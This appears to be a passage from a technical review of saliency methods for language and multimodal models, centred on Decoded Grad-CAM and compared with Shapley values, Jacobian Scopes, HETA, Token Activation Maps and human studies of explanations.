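(The uncertain count is for an entry that prints a backslash next to "yesterday", which may be a separate token.)

The published Shapley list of words shared by World and Sci/Tech is identical to the one for World and Business, which must be a mistake. It contains "NEW", which is also on the Sports list, so "NEW" should also be among the words shared by Sports and Sci/Tech, but it isn't. Over the other five pairs, the overlap is 25 per cent for Shapley values and between 3 and 4 per cent for the decoded method. On SST-2, the two classes share no words at layer 7 and between three and six words with each of the three AllenNLP explainers.

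The improvement on AG News is large, but the comparison again omits undecoded layer saliency, and this time it also omits layer 0 Grad-CAM. The improvement could therefore come from the layer, the decoding or neither.

On SST-2, how the methods treat negative scores may explain much of the difference between integrated gradients and decoded Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients put "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" among the top words for positive reviews. If the AllenNLP explainers report how much a word matters regardless of direction, "tedious" would count as important in a favourable review even though it counted against the label. Decoded Grad-CAM would remove it by setting negative totals to zero. Layer 0 Grad-CAM also sets them to zero, so it would be the obvious control.

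The rarity weight also strongly affects the lists. With the usual formula and natural logarithms, a token found in 5 of the 50,000 articles has a weight of 9.2, while one found in 5,000 has a weight of 2.3. The rarer token needs only a quarter as much saliency to reach the same total. This probably explains why the lists are full of fragments such as "ONDON" and "ASHINGTON", which come from place names in capitals at the start of news stories. A word in nearly every article has a weight close to zero, so "and" and "the" could hardly reach a list however strongly a method highlighted them. The test therefore can't show whether decoding fixes the problem Hou and Castanon complain about in the phrase "unflinchingly bleak and desperate".

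A useful baseline would give every word the same saliency score. Each word's total would then be its count times its rarity, a standard formula for finding keywords. The resulting lists would probably look sensible for news topics, although they would contain no information about how the classifier uses words. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a good result comes from the saliency scores.

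### Two highlighted sentences

The appendix also shows maps of individual texts that the classifiers labelled correctly. One is a review that calls a film "so unremittingly awful that labeling it a dog probably constitutes cruelty to canines". All four methods emphasise "awful" and the first part of "unremittingly". The AllenNLP explainers also highlight "it", "dog" and "constitutes", which Hou and Castanon consider unrelated to the sentiment. The decoded map is cleaner, but "dog" is an insult here and the joke depends on it, so a classifier that captured the sentence's meaning could well have used the word. The cleaner map may therefore omit part of the reason for the label.

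The decoded map is less clear for a business story about United Airlines pilots, who "would drop their opposition" to a plan to end traditional pensions. It strongly highlights "pensions" and gives some weight to "union", but it also marks "carrier", "drop" and "Airlines". "Carrier" and "Airlines" are reasonable signs of a business story, but "drop" is odd because its use here has nothing to do with business. The classifier may have learned to associate "drop" with falling share prices, in which case the highlight reveals a real shortcut. Or the output head may have shifted saliency to it from another position. On the same story, Shapley values mark "contract" and "union leaders" but also heavily emphasize "United", so neither map is clearly better.

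### When a shared word is real evidence

Low overlap is a good sign only if the classifier uses different words for different classes. Suppose "London" at the start of a story adds 2 to the score for World, 2 to the score for Business and nothing to the scores for the other two classes. The word helps the classifier rule out Sports, so a faithful map for either World or Business has to show it, even though this increases the overlap between them.

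This depends on which question the map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), which deals with images, separates maps of what supports one class from maps of what favours one class over another. For the second kind, the position score would be

$$s_i^{c} - s_i^{c'} ,$$

because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. "London" would get 2 − 2 = 0 in a map of why a story is World rather than Business. Decoded Grad-CAM produces the first kind of map, where the word should stay. *CASE* (2025) likewise points out that features supporting one class can support another, and proposes a method designed to pick out the ones that don't.

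A method can also get a perfect overlap score using only the classifier's label. It could keep a list of typical words for each class, with no word on more than one list, and highlight the ones that appear in the text. The words highlighted for different classes would then never overlap, regardless of what the classifier had used.

Other researchers also measure whether maps differ between classes, but they usually compare maps for two classes on the same text. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classifies this property under plausibility. Hou and Castanon's test compares maps across different texts, where the same word can legitimately contribute to opposite labels. For example, "funny" supports a positive label in "very funny" and may matter just as much to a negative label in "not funny".

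Hou and Castanon reply that words shared between classes may matter to a text's structure without distinguishing the classes, and that their method leaves out this structural information. The shared words don't fit this explanation very well. On AG News, many are place names, weekdays and news agencies, which are conventions of news writing rather than grammar. On SST-2, they include "creepy", "dreadful" and "stupid", which express opinions. At layer 6, World and Business still share "Reuters" and pieces of three city names, so starting from a higher layer doesn't remove all of these conventions.

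### Does decoding favour content words?

Decoding could make a map look more meaningful by moving credit from function words, such as "and", to content words, such as "bleak". Suppose the position scores in "bleak and desperate" are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The head decodes the two adjectives' positions as 90 per cent their own word. At "and", it gives 50 per cent to "and" and 20 per cent to each adjective. The decoded scores are then

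$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.46$$

for each adjective and 0.25 for "and". The word with the highest score has become the one with the lowest.

The decoded map is right if the hidden state at "and" mostly carries information about the two adjectives, but wrong if the classifier learned that negative reviews tend to join two adjectives with "and". The map looks the same in both cases, and most readers would prefer it to the undecoded one.

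Decoding could also have the opposite effect. Common words are most often the right answer in masked language modelling, so the head may assign them more probability when its prediction is uncertain, moving credit from "bleak" to "and". Function words are also repeated more often than most words, which can inflate their merged scores. Hou and Castanon don't report which effect is larger. One could easily measure this by comparing the share of the total score that falls on function words at layer 7 before and after decoding.

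That comparison would show whether decoding shifts credit towards content words. To judge whether the shift is correct, the experimenter also needs to know which words the classifier uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that makes this possible. They plant a word in the training texts as a shortcut to the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether saliency methods rank it near the top.

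The planted word should be a function word, such as "thus", added only to negative reviews. If undecoded saliency at layer 7 ranked "thus" first and the decoded map ranked it tenth, decoding would obscure the real reason for the prediction. A second version could plant "thus" only in World and Business stories, leaving the other two classes unchanged. A faithful method should then list "thus" for both World and Business, so a method whose lists still had no overlap would fail.

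### What studies with people have found

A faithful highlight can confuse people even when it contains no noise. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied fake hotel reviews, in which "Chicago" is a real sign of deception. They suggest that fake reviewers tend to repeat the hotel's full name, including the city. In a lab study, all eight participants were confused when they saw only the highlighted words, and some invented explanations unrelated to the model. Adding a sentence about the pattern behind each word helped them reason about it. In a separate study with 220 people, those who had seen such descriptions were better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the words.

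"ASHINGTON" in a news story is a similar case. Omitting it may make the map easier to read, but briefly explaining why it matters would be more informative.

Highlighting words doesn't seem to help people much with labelling texts. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023), people labelled film texts whose words were coloured according to SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values), LIME, attention or random numbers. On movie reviews, accuracy was 95.2 per cent with random colours and between 95.4 and 96.4 per cent with the three real methods. People took 11.2 seconds per text with random colours and 10.5 to 10.8 seconds with the real methods. On one of two film-genre tasks, accuracy was lower with SHAP (80 per cent) than with random colours (83 per cent).

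The attention method uses the start marker's attention in the last layer and keeps each position matched to its own input word. It did about as well as SHAP and LIME, so people may not need decoding to use a saliency map from a late layer. But all the methods performed similarly to random colours, and Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their study measures whether colours help people find the right label, not whether they understand the model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps for images, warns that results for these two kinds of task can differ.

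Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested understanding more directly. They showed 200 people curves with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped the part that decided the class by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Average accuracy was 69, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent respectively, where guessing would give 50. The drop from 69 to 62.5 per cent could be chance, but accuracy at 70 and 55 per cent overlap was clearly lower than with perfect highlights. Some people who saw perfect highlights still scored close to 50 per cent.

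Baer and colleagues used curves rather than sentences so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Still, the result suggests that changing layers might have to improve faithfulness a lot before a reader could notice the difference.

Asking people which map they prefer is easier, but it can mislead. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated written explanations of fake-review decisions above word highlighting on all six qualities in the survey, including understandability. But Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked their ability to predict the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. With a less faithful map, a high rating may be poor evidence of what the reader has understood.

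Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that colouring a word's neighbours in a saliency map changes how important the word seems to readers. If decoding removes the colour from "and", readers may therefore judge "bleak" and "desperate" differently even if their scores stay the same.

### A study that compares layers

A study of Decoded Grad-CAM should measure how well people can predict the classifier's labels, including its mistakes. Participants would first see example texts with the classifier's labels. Each group's examples would have either maps from layer 0, undecoded maps from layer 7, decoded maps from layer 7, random highlights or no highlights. All the maps should colour the same number of words at the same strengths. Participants would then predict the classifier's labels on new texts without highlights.

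Removing the highlights for the second part matters because a map can reveal the predicted label. If decoded maps colour only favourable words whenever the classifier predicts "positive", a reader can infer the prediction from the colours without learning anything about the classifier.

Language models are cheaper than human participants but not yet a reliable substitute for them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's labels on several datasets, including AG News. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 per cent with only the class names and no explanations. Adding explanations changed their predictions little, and Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solve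 the classification task themselves. People could also classify movie reviews themselves, so a human study should include many of the classifier's mistakes too.

The study should also plant a shortcut in the classifier, such as the word "thus", so the correct answer is known, and ask participants which words they think the classifier relies on. A map would fail this part if it never led participants to "thus", even if they found it pleasant.

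Such a study would need many people. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many, which is about 200 per group or 1,000 across the five groups.

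## Generative and multimodal models

RoBERTa's output head predicts the word at each position, while the head of a generative model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts the next word. Decoded Grad-CAM interprets the head's probabilities as a record of which words went into a hidden state. In a generative model, it would therefore assign a position's score to likely next words instead of words already in the input.

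### A prompt with a repeated name

Suppose a model reads "Anna Smith sang. Anna" and continues with "Smith". The numbers below are invented, and they leave out the full stop.

| | "Anna" (first) | "Smith" | "sang" | "Anna" (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position score for the next word "Smith" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Decoding weight for "Anna" | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Decoding weight for "Smith" | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
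| Decoding weight for "sang" | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

Equation 6 gives "Smith" 0.71, "sang" 0.11 and "Anna" 0, even though the second "Anna" has the highest position score because it identifies whose surname the model should give. Almost all of the score for "Smith" comes from the position of the second "Anna". The position of "Smith" itself has a score of 0.8 but adds little to the map, because the head predicts a verb there and most verbs aren't in the prompt.

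The map still looks sensible because "Smith" is the word the model copied, so the repetition hides the error. If the prompt had no repetition, most of the likely next words would not appear in it, and the method would discard most of the score.

A generative model also processes text from left to right, so a hidden state can't contain a word that comes later. The weight of 0.02 for "Smith" at the first "Anna" must therefore be wrong. Anyone who tries the method on such a model can check for such errors by adding up the decoding weight that goes to words that haven't appeared yet.

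At the last layer, only the last position can have a nonzero score, as with the start marker in RoBERTa. If that score is positive, the map just ranks the prompt's words by how likely each is to come next.

### Possible repairs

Shifting the decoding weights by one position doesn't help, because the output head at the first "Anna" computes the probability of "Smith" before the model has read that word. The probability therefore measures how predictable "Smith" was.

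A simpler fix is to leave each score at its own position. Grad-ELLM does this with its attention-based scores, and Huang and Chan tested it on Llama and Mistral with mixed results. The drawback is that later positions can draw on more text. In the upper layers, an undecoded map will also tend to highlight the last word of the prompt, just as RoBERTa's scores are likely to concentrate on the start marker.

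One could also compare each hidden state with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding. In GPT-2 this changes little, because the model uses the same matrix for both. Even in models with separate matrices, the comparison would probably work only in the lower layers. When Brunner and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states directly with layer-0 vectors, the method began to fail after about layer 4, and Voita and colleagues found that a next-word model loses information about the current word from layer to layer.

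The third repair is to train a readout at each layer to predict the current word. This needs no labels, since the target is the token already at that position. Brunner and colleagues' linear maps recovered the current word well on BERT, so the method may also work on generative models. But a more accurate readout puts more weight on each position's own word, and so moves the scores less.

Brunner and colleagues measured only how often they could recover the words, so their results don't show whether either kind of decoding would make a saliency map of a generative model more faithful.

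### Layer saliency and the Jacobian lens

The first half of Decoded Grad-CAM, the position scores, carries over to generative models without difficulty. The score of a chosen next word $n$ takes the place of the class score. It is

$$y = u_n \cdot \hat h ,$$

where $u_n$ is the word's row in the unembedding and $\hat h$ is the final hidden state at the last position, after the last normalization. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian from the hidden state $h_i$ at layer $l$ to $\hat h$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $h_i$ is $J_i^\top u_n$, so gradient times activation is

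$$s_i = u_n^\top J_i\, h_i .$$

The Jacobian lens scores the same word at the same position, before the softmax, with

$$u_n^\top\, \mathrm{norm}\big(\bar J\, h_i\big) ,$$

where $\bar J$ is the average Jacobian for the layer. Apart from where the normalization comes in, the formulas differ only in the Jacobian. $J_i$ describes how one position affects the last position of this prompt, while $\bar J$ averages over many prompts and over all the later positions in them.

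*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains why the lens averages Jacobians across prompts. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses that concept in that context. Averaging isolates the general tendency, but a saliency map has to show how the model uses the concept in a particular context.

For the prompt "Anna left Paris for Rome. She now lives in", the lens might return "France" at "Paris", because similar hidden states often lead models to mention France. The position score for "Rome" at "Paris" instead estimates how the hidden state at "Paris" affects the prediction of "Rome". It could be positive if "Paris" helps the model expect a city, or negative if "Paris" competes with "Rome" as the answer.

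A saliency map shows one word's score at every position in the prompt. These scores share the same units, so they can be compared across positions. A lens readout shows every word's score at a single position, and its scores are harder to compare across positions because the normalization rescales each one separately.

Replacing the output head with the Jacobian lens wouldn't fix Decoded Grad-CAM, because the lens returns words the model is likely to output, which may not be the words in its input.

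### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, avoid the decoding problem by taking the Jacobian at layer 0, where each position still holds a single token. Let $x_i$ be the layer-0 vector at position $i$, and choose a direction $d$ in the space of final hidden states. The token's score is

$$\left\lVert d^\top \frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert .$$

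This score is the largest change along $d$ that a small, fixed-size change in $x_i$ can cause. It has no sign, and the gradient is not multiplied by the token's vector. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens.

The three Scopes use different directions. Semantic Scope uses $u_n$, so its score is the size of the gradient for one chosen word. In one example, a Llama model's prediction that a person is "liberal" depends most on "Columbia", while its prediction of "conservative" depends most on "the South".

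Temperature Scope uses the direction of $\hat h$ itself. Making $\hat h$ longer multiplies every word's score by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the most likely words. This Scope therefore shows which tokens affect the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for number sequences. When Llama continued a chaotic sequence with recurring patterns, earlier stretches that resembled the latest numbers had the most influence.

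Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $\hat h$ would alter the whole distribution over next words the most. This is the leading eigenvector of

$$F = U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)U ,$$

where $U$ is the unembedding and $p$ lists the next-word probabilities. The formula is easier to understand when only two words are possible. It then becomes

$$F = p_1 p_2\,(u_1-u_2)(u_1-u_2)^\top ,$$

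so the Fisher direction is the difference between the two words' unembedding rows. In this case, Fisher Scope measures which tokens affect the choice between the two words. Semantic Scope would also highlight a token that raised both words' scores equally and left the choice unchanged.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a story passage or of an English translation from German. They set the vectors of the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens to zero and summarized the drop in the correct word's log-probability as a score, where more negative is better.

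| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input × gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

The best Scope beat the best older method significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though many of the wins were small. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because the best of three Scopes is set against the best of only two older methods, and they were both chosen on the test passages. The input × gradient baseline differs slightly from the gradient times input used elsewhere. It takes the length of the feature-by-feature product instead of its sum, so it ignores signs too.

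More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scopes do well without being given the correct word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are the same ones its likely predictions depend on. The two-word case may also help explain Fisher Scope's result, because when the model's probability is split between the correct word and one other, the Fisher direction already contrasts the two.

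The type of masking also mattered. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zeros, integrated gradients no longer performed best on Gemma-3 4B translation. On the smaller Gemma, all the gradient methods performed almost the same.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first derivatives miss too much, and combine three other measures. The score of prompt token $i$ is

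$$M_i\,\big(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\big) .$$

$M_i$ follows attention through the layers to the position being explained and accounts for the size of the value vectors. The $M_i$ weights are nonnegative and sum to one over the prompt. $S_i$ uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's vector changes. $I_i$ is the change in the next-word distribution when the token is masked. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between $S_i$ and $I_i$.

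A gradient can be zero even though a larger change would alter the output. This is the argument for using curvature, but curvature often fails in the same place. In the earlier example of an output that stops rising at 1, the curvature at 2 is also zero. Pramanik and colleagues use the example of $\log(1+e^z)$ for very negative $z$. At $z=-5$, its slope is 0.0067 and its second derivative is 0.0066, so the Hessian adds almost nothing there. Masking handles the problem better because it makes a large change, though it takes a forward pass for every token.

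Multiplying by $M_i$ also gives a low score to a token with little attention flow, even if masking it changes the prediction a lot.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts, each combining a story excerpt, a science passage and a question about the science. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and the answer is "leaves". A good method should highlight the relevant words in the science passage and ignore the story. The test subtracts the score on the story from the score on the relevant science words.

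| Method | GPT-J | Llama | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| TDD-backward | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |

HETA ranks first on all four models, ahead of ReAgent, a model-agnostic method for generative models. But the numbers don't fit the stated definition. If HETA's scores are never negative and add up to one over the paragraph, the difference can't exceed 1, so a result of 5.10 is impossible. The test may use a different scaling, but until someone explains it, only the ranking is usable. The labels for the relevant words came from two language models, although they appear as human annotations in the table's caption.

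TDD-backward is the closest method in the table to Decoded Grad-CAM because both score prompt words by passing hidden states through the output head. Pramanik and colleagues criticize it for confusing correlation with causation and for depending heavily on which alternative word the user contrasts with the target. Its poor result is consistent with the next-word problem, but integrated gradients did about as badly without using the head, so the head may not be the cause.

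Pramanik and colleagues also report that HETA is more faithful than competing methods on the soft metrics that Zhao and Shan adapted for generative models. Huang and Chan found that a method can score higher on those metrics by keeping more of the text, so the comparison needs to be repeated with each method keeping the same amount.

### Image patches instead of words

A multimodal model cuts an image into patches and turns each into a vector that the language model can process alongside the prompt. A saliency score at an image position can be overlaid directly on the picture, much as in the original Grad-CAM, without decoding into words. The location is only approximate because attention mixes information between patches.

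The output head can then serve a different purpose. Hou and Castanon start from a position and ask which words it contains. The Token Activation Map, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, starts from a generated word $n$ and scores each image position by

$$A_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_n \cdot h_i\big) ,$$

where $h_i$ is the final hidden state at that position. This is a class activation map, with the whole vocabulary as the classes.

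Li and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM gives the same map, because the gradient is the word's row of the unembedding and Grad-CAM applies the same weights at every position. The true gradient is zero at every image position in this last layer. In the notation used for layer saliency, $J_i$ is zero, and the map replaces it with the identity matrix. A bright patch therefore has a hidden state that matches the word "fork", but this doesn't show that the patch caused the model to say "fork".

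### Subtracting earlier words

Another problem is that the raw maps for different words can overlap. If a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Li and colleagues found that related words tend to have similar maps, and they try to remove the overlap.

They first combine the maps of all earlier words in the prompt and answer into an interference map $E$. The weight of each earlier word depends on how strongly the unembedding row for "fork" matches the hidden state at that word's position. Earlier copies of "fork" get a weight of zero. The method then subtracts a multiple of $E$:

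$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A - sE), \qquad s = \frac{\sum_i A_i E_i}{\sum_i E_i^2} .$$

This value of $s$ makes the remaining map as small as possible in the least-squares sense. Suppose the picture has three patches, showing a fork, a plate and a table. The map for "fork" is (5, 4, 1) and the interference map is (1, 4, 1). Then $s = 22/18$, or about 1.22, and subtracting the scaled interference map and applying the ReLU gives (3.8, 0, 0), which highlights only the fork patch.

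The step that Li and colleagues call estimated causal inference is a regression between two maps, and it can remove real evidence. If a caption says "a dog, a friendly animal", the maps for "dog" and "animal" may be nearly the same because both words refer to the same thing. If "dog" dominates the interference map, the subtraction leaves almost nothing for "animal". The method protects only identical tokens, so synonyms and descriptions of the same object can still lose evidence.

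A filter then removes isolated bright or dark patches. It sorts the nine values in each 3-by-3 window and averages them with weights that are highest for the median. Values further from the median get more weight when the nine values vary more relative to their mean. An ordinary median filter would lose small responses, and an ordinary Gaussian filter would keep too much noise.

The main test measures how well the map for a noun overlaps with a hand-drawn outline of the object. For function words such as "the", it measures how much of the image stays dark. These are the results for a Qwen2-VL model with 2 billion parameters on captions of everyday photographs:

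| Method | Objects (%) | Function words (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding alone | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| With subtraction | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| With filter | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| With both | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 52.4 | 16.7 |
| Attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |

Both steps help, and on these captions the combined score rose by 5.5 to 11 points for all seven models in the study. Subtraction mainly darkens the maps for function words, which is an improvement only if the model used no visual evidence for them. On another dataset, GranDf, the same Qwen model's overlap with objects rose by less than one point, while its function-word score rose by 27 points.

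AttnLRP could be faithful despite its low score, because it highlights few patches. A method that correctly marked only the prongs of a fork would overlap poorly with an outline of the whole fork. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure plausibility. They argue that masking tests don't work for these models because hiding part of the image changes the generated text. This objection isn't decisive, because a test can keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability changes as parts of the image are hidden.

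Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, applied the method to the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt. Maps for concrete objects were only slightly more concentrated than maps for style or mood. On a scale where 1 means completely even, maps for objects averaged 0.953 and maps for mood averaged 0.968. For objects that a separate segmentation model could find, the average overlap between the map and the segmentation was only 0.233.

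The model named the artist correctly about 82 per cent of the time but the title only 28 per cent. When the artist was right, 93 per cent of the measured evidence came from the image rather than the text, compared with 85 per cent when the artist was wrong. Fanelli and colleagues consider this difference too weak to identify individual errors. They found no significant difference between correct and incorrect titles.

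### GLIMPSE and the noise from early layers

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) produces a saliency map for a whole answer instead of one word. At each layer, it multiplies attention by its positive gradient, gives more weight to attention heads that focus on relevant positions, and passes the result up through the layers. It then averages the maps of the generated words, giving more weight to words that the model predicted confidently and that relate closely to the prompt.

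On questions about images, using a Qwen2.5-VL model with 32 billion parameters, GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with maps of where people looked for the answer. The best rival reached 0.171. Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests that tracked the log-likelihood of the model's response:

| Map, with 30 per cent of patches changed | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
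|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Best rival | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps did best, although they contain no information about the model. The test must therefore partly measure whether a map finds the patches anyone would need to answer the question, so a saliency method could do well even if its maps had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

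The choice of layers made a large difference. On another measure of agreement with people, an older method that also combines attention with gradients scored −0.205 with all layers and 0.591 with only the last twelve. GLIMPSE scored 1.014 with all layers, but fell to −0.210 without its depth weighting, which favours later layers. With the published setting, the depth weight falls by a factor of about 55 going back 20 layers, so the last layers contribute most even when all are used. Using only the last 20 layers lowered the score slightly, to 0.984.

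GLIMPSE can also make the text easier to read by moving relevance from function words to related content words. Shen leaves this step out of the final image map because function words can determine the next prediction. Decoded Grad-CAM can make the same kind of shift, but users can't turn it off.

### Grounding words with the logit lens

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues proposed applying the logit lens to image patches at every layer. If a model mentions a dog but no patch gives the word "dog" a high probability at any layer, the model has probably invented the dog. The patches with the highest probabilities also show roughly where an object is.

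*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025) shows that the logit lens can fail to flag a false answer. If a model says that a person's hair is green when only the jacket is, the logit lens still finds green patches in the image, so the answer passes the check. The unembedding row for "green" is the same in every sentence, so it can't distinguish green hair from a green jacket.

ContextualLens, an alternative to the logit lens, averages the hidden states of the answer's words at a middle layer and compares the result with the hidden state of each image patch, without using the vocabulary. The hidden state at "green" also contains information about what is supposed to be green. On questions that ask Qwen2-VL to compare two objects, average precision in detecting wrong answers was 0.685 for ContextualLens, 0.558 for the logit lens and 0.548 for random guessing. On counting questions,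 the model's output probabilities did better than either lens, probably because a picture of a car has little in common with the word "two".

Comparing hidden states might also replace decoding in text. But an earlier method by Phukan and colleagues, which matches answer words to document words this way, did poorly in Pramanik and colleagues' test, scoring between −0.21 and −0.30. Pramanik and colleagues say it works mainly when the answer repeats the document's wording.

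The best layers vary with the method. For InternLM-VL, Phukan and colleagues found that image states from layer 13 and text states from layer 27 worked consistently well for detecting errors. Shen's results favour the last third of the network, while Fanelli and colleagues cite work in which object names were most readable at image positions in the middle to late layers. Li and colleagues use the final layer. These studies use different models and measure different things, so they don't identify a single best layer. Layer saliency would allow a fairer comparison, because $u_n^\top J_i h_i$ gives every image position a score at any layer below the last. A deletion test with a fixed answer could then compare the layers of one model directly.
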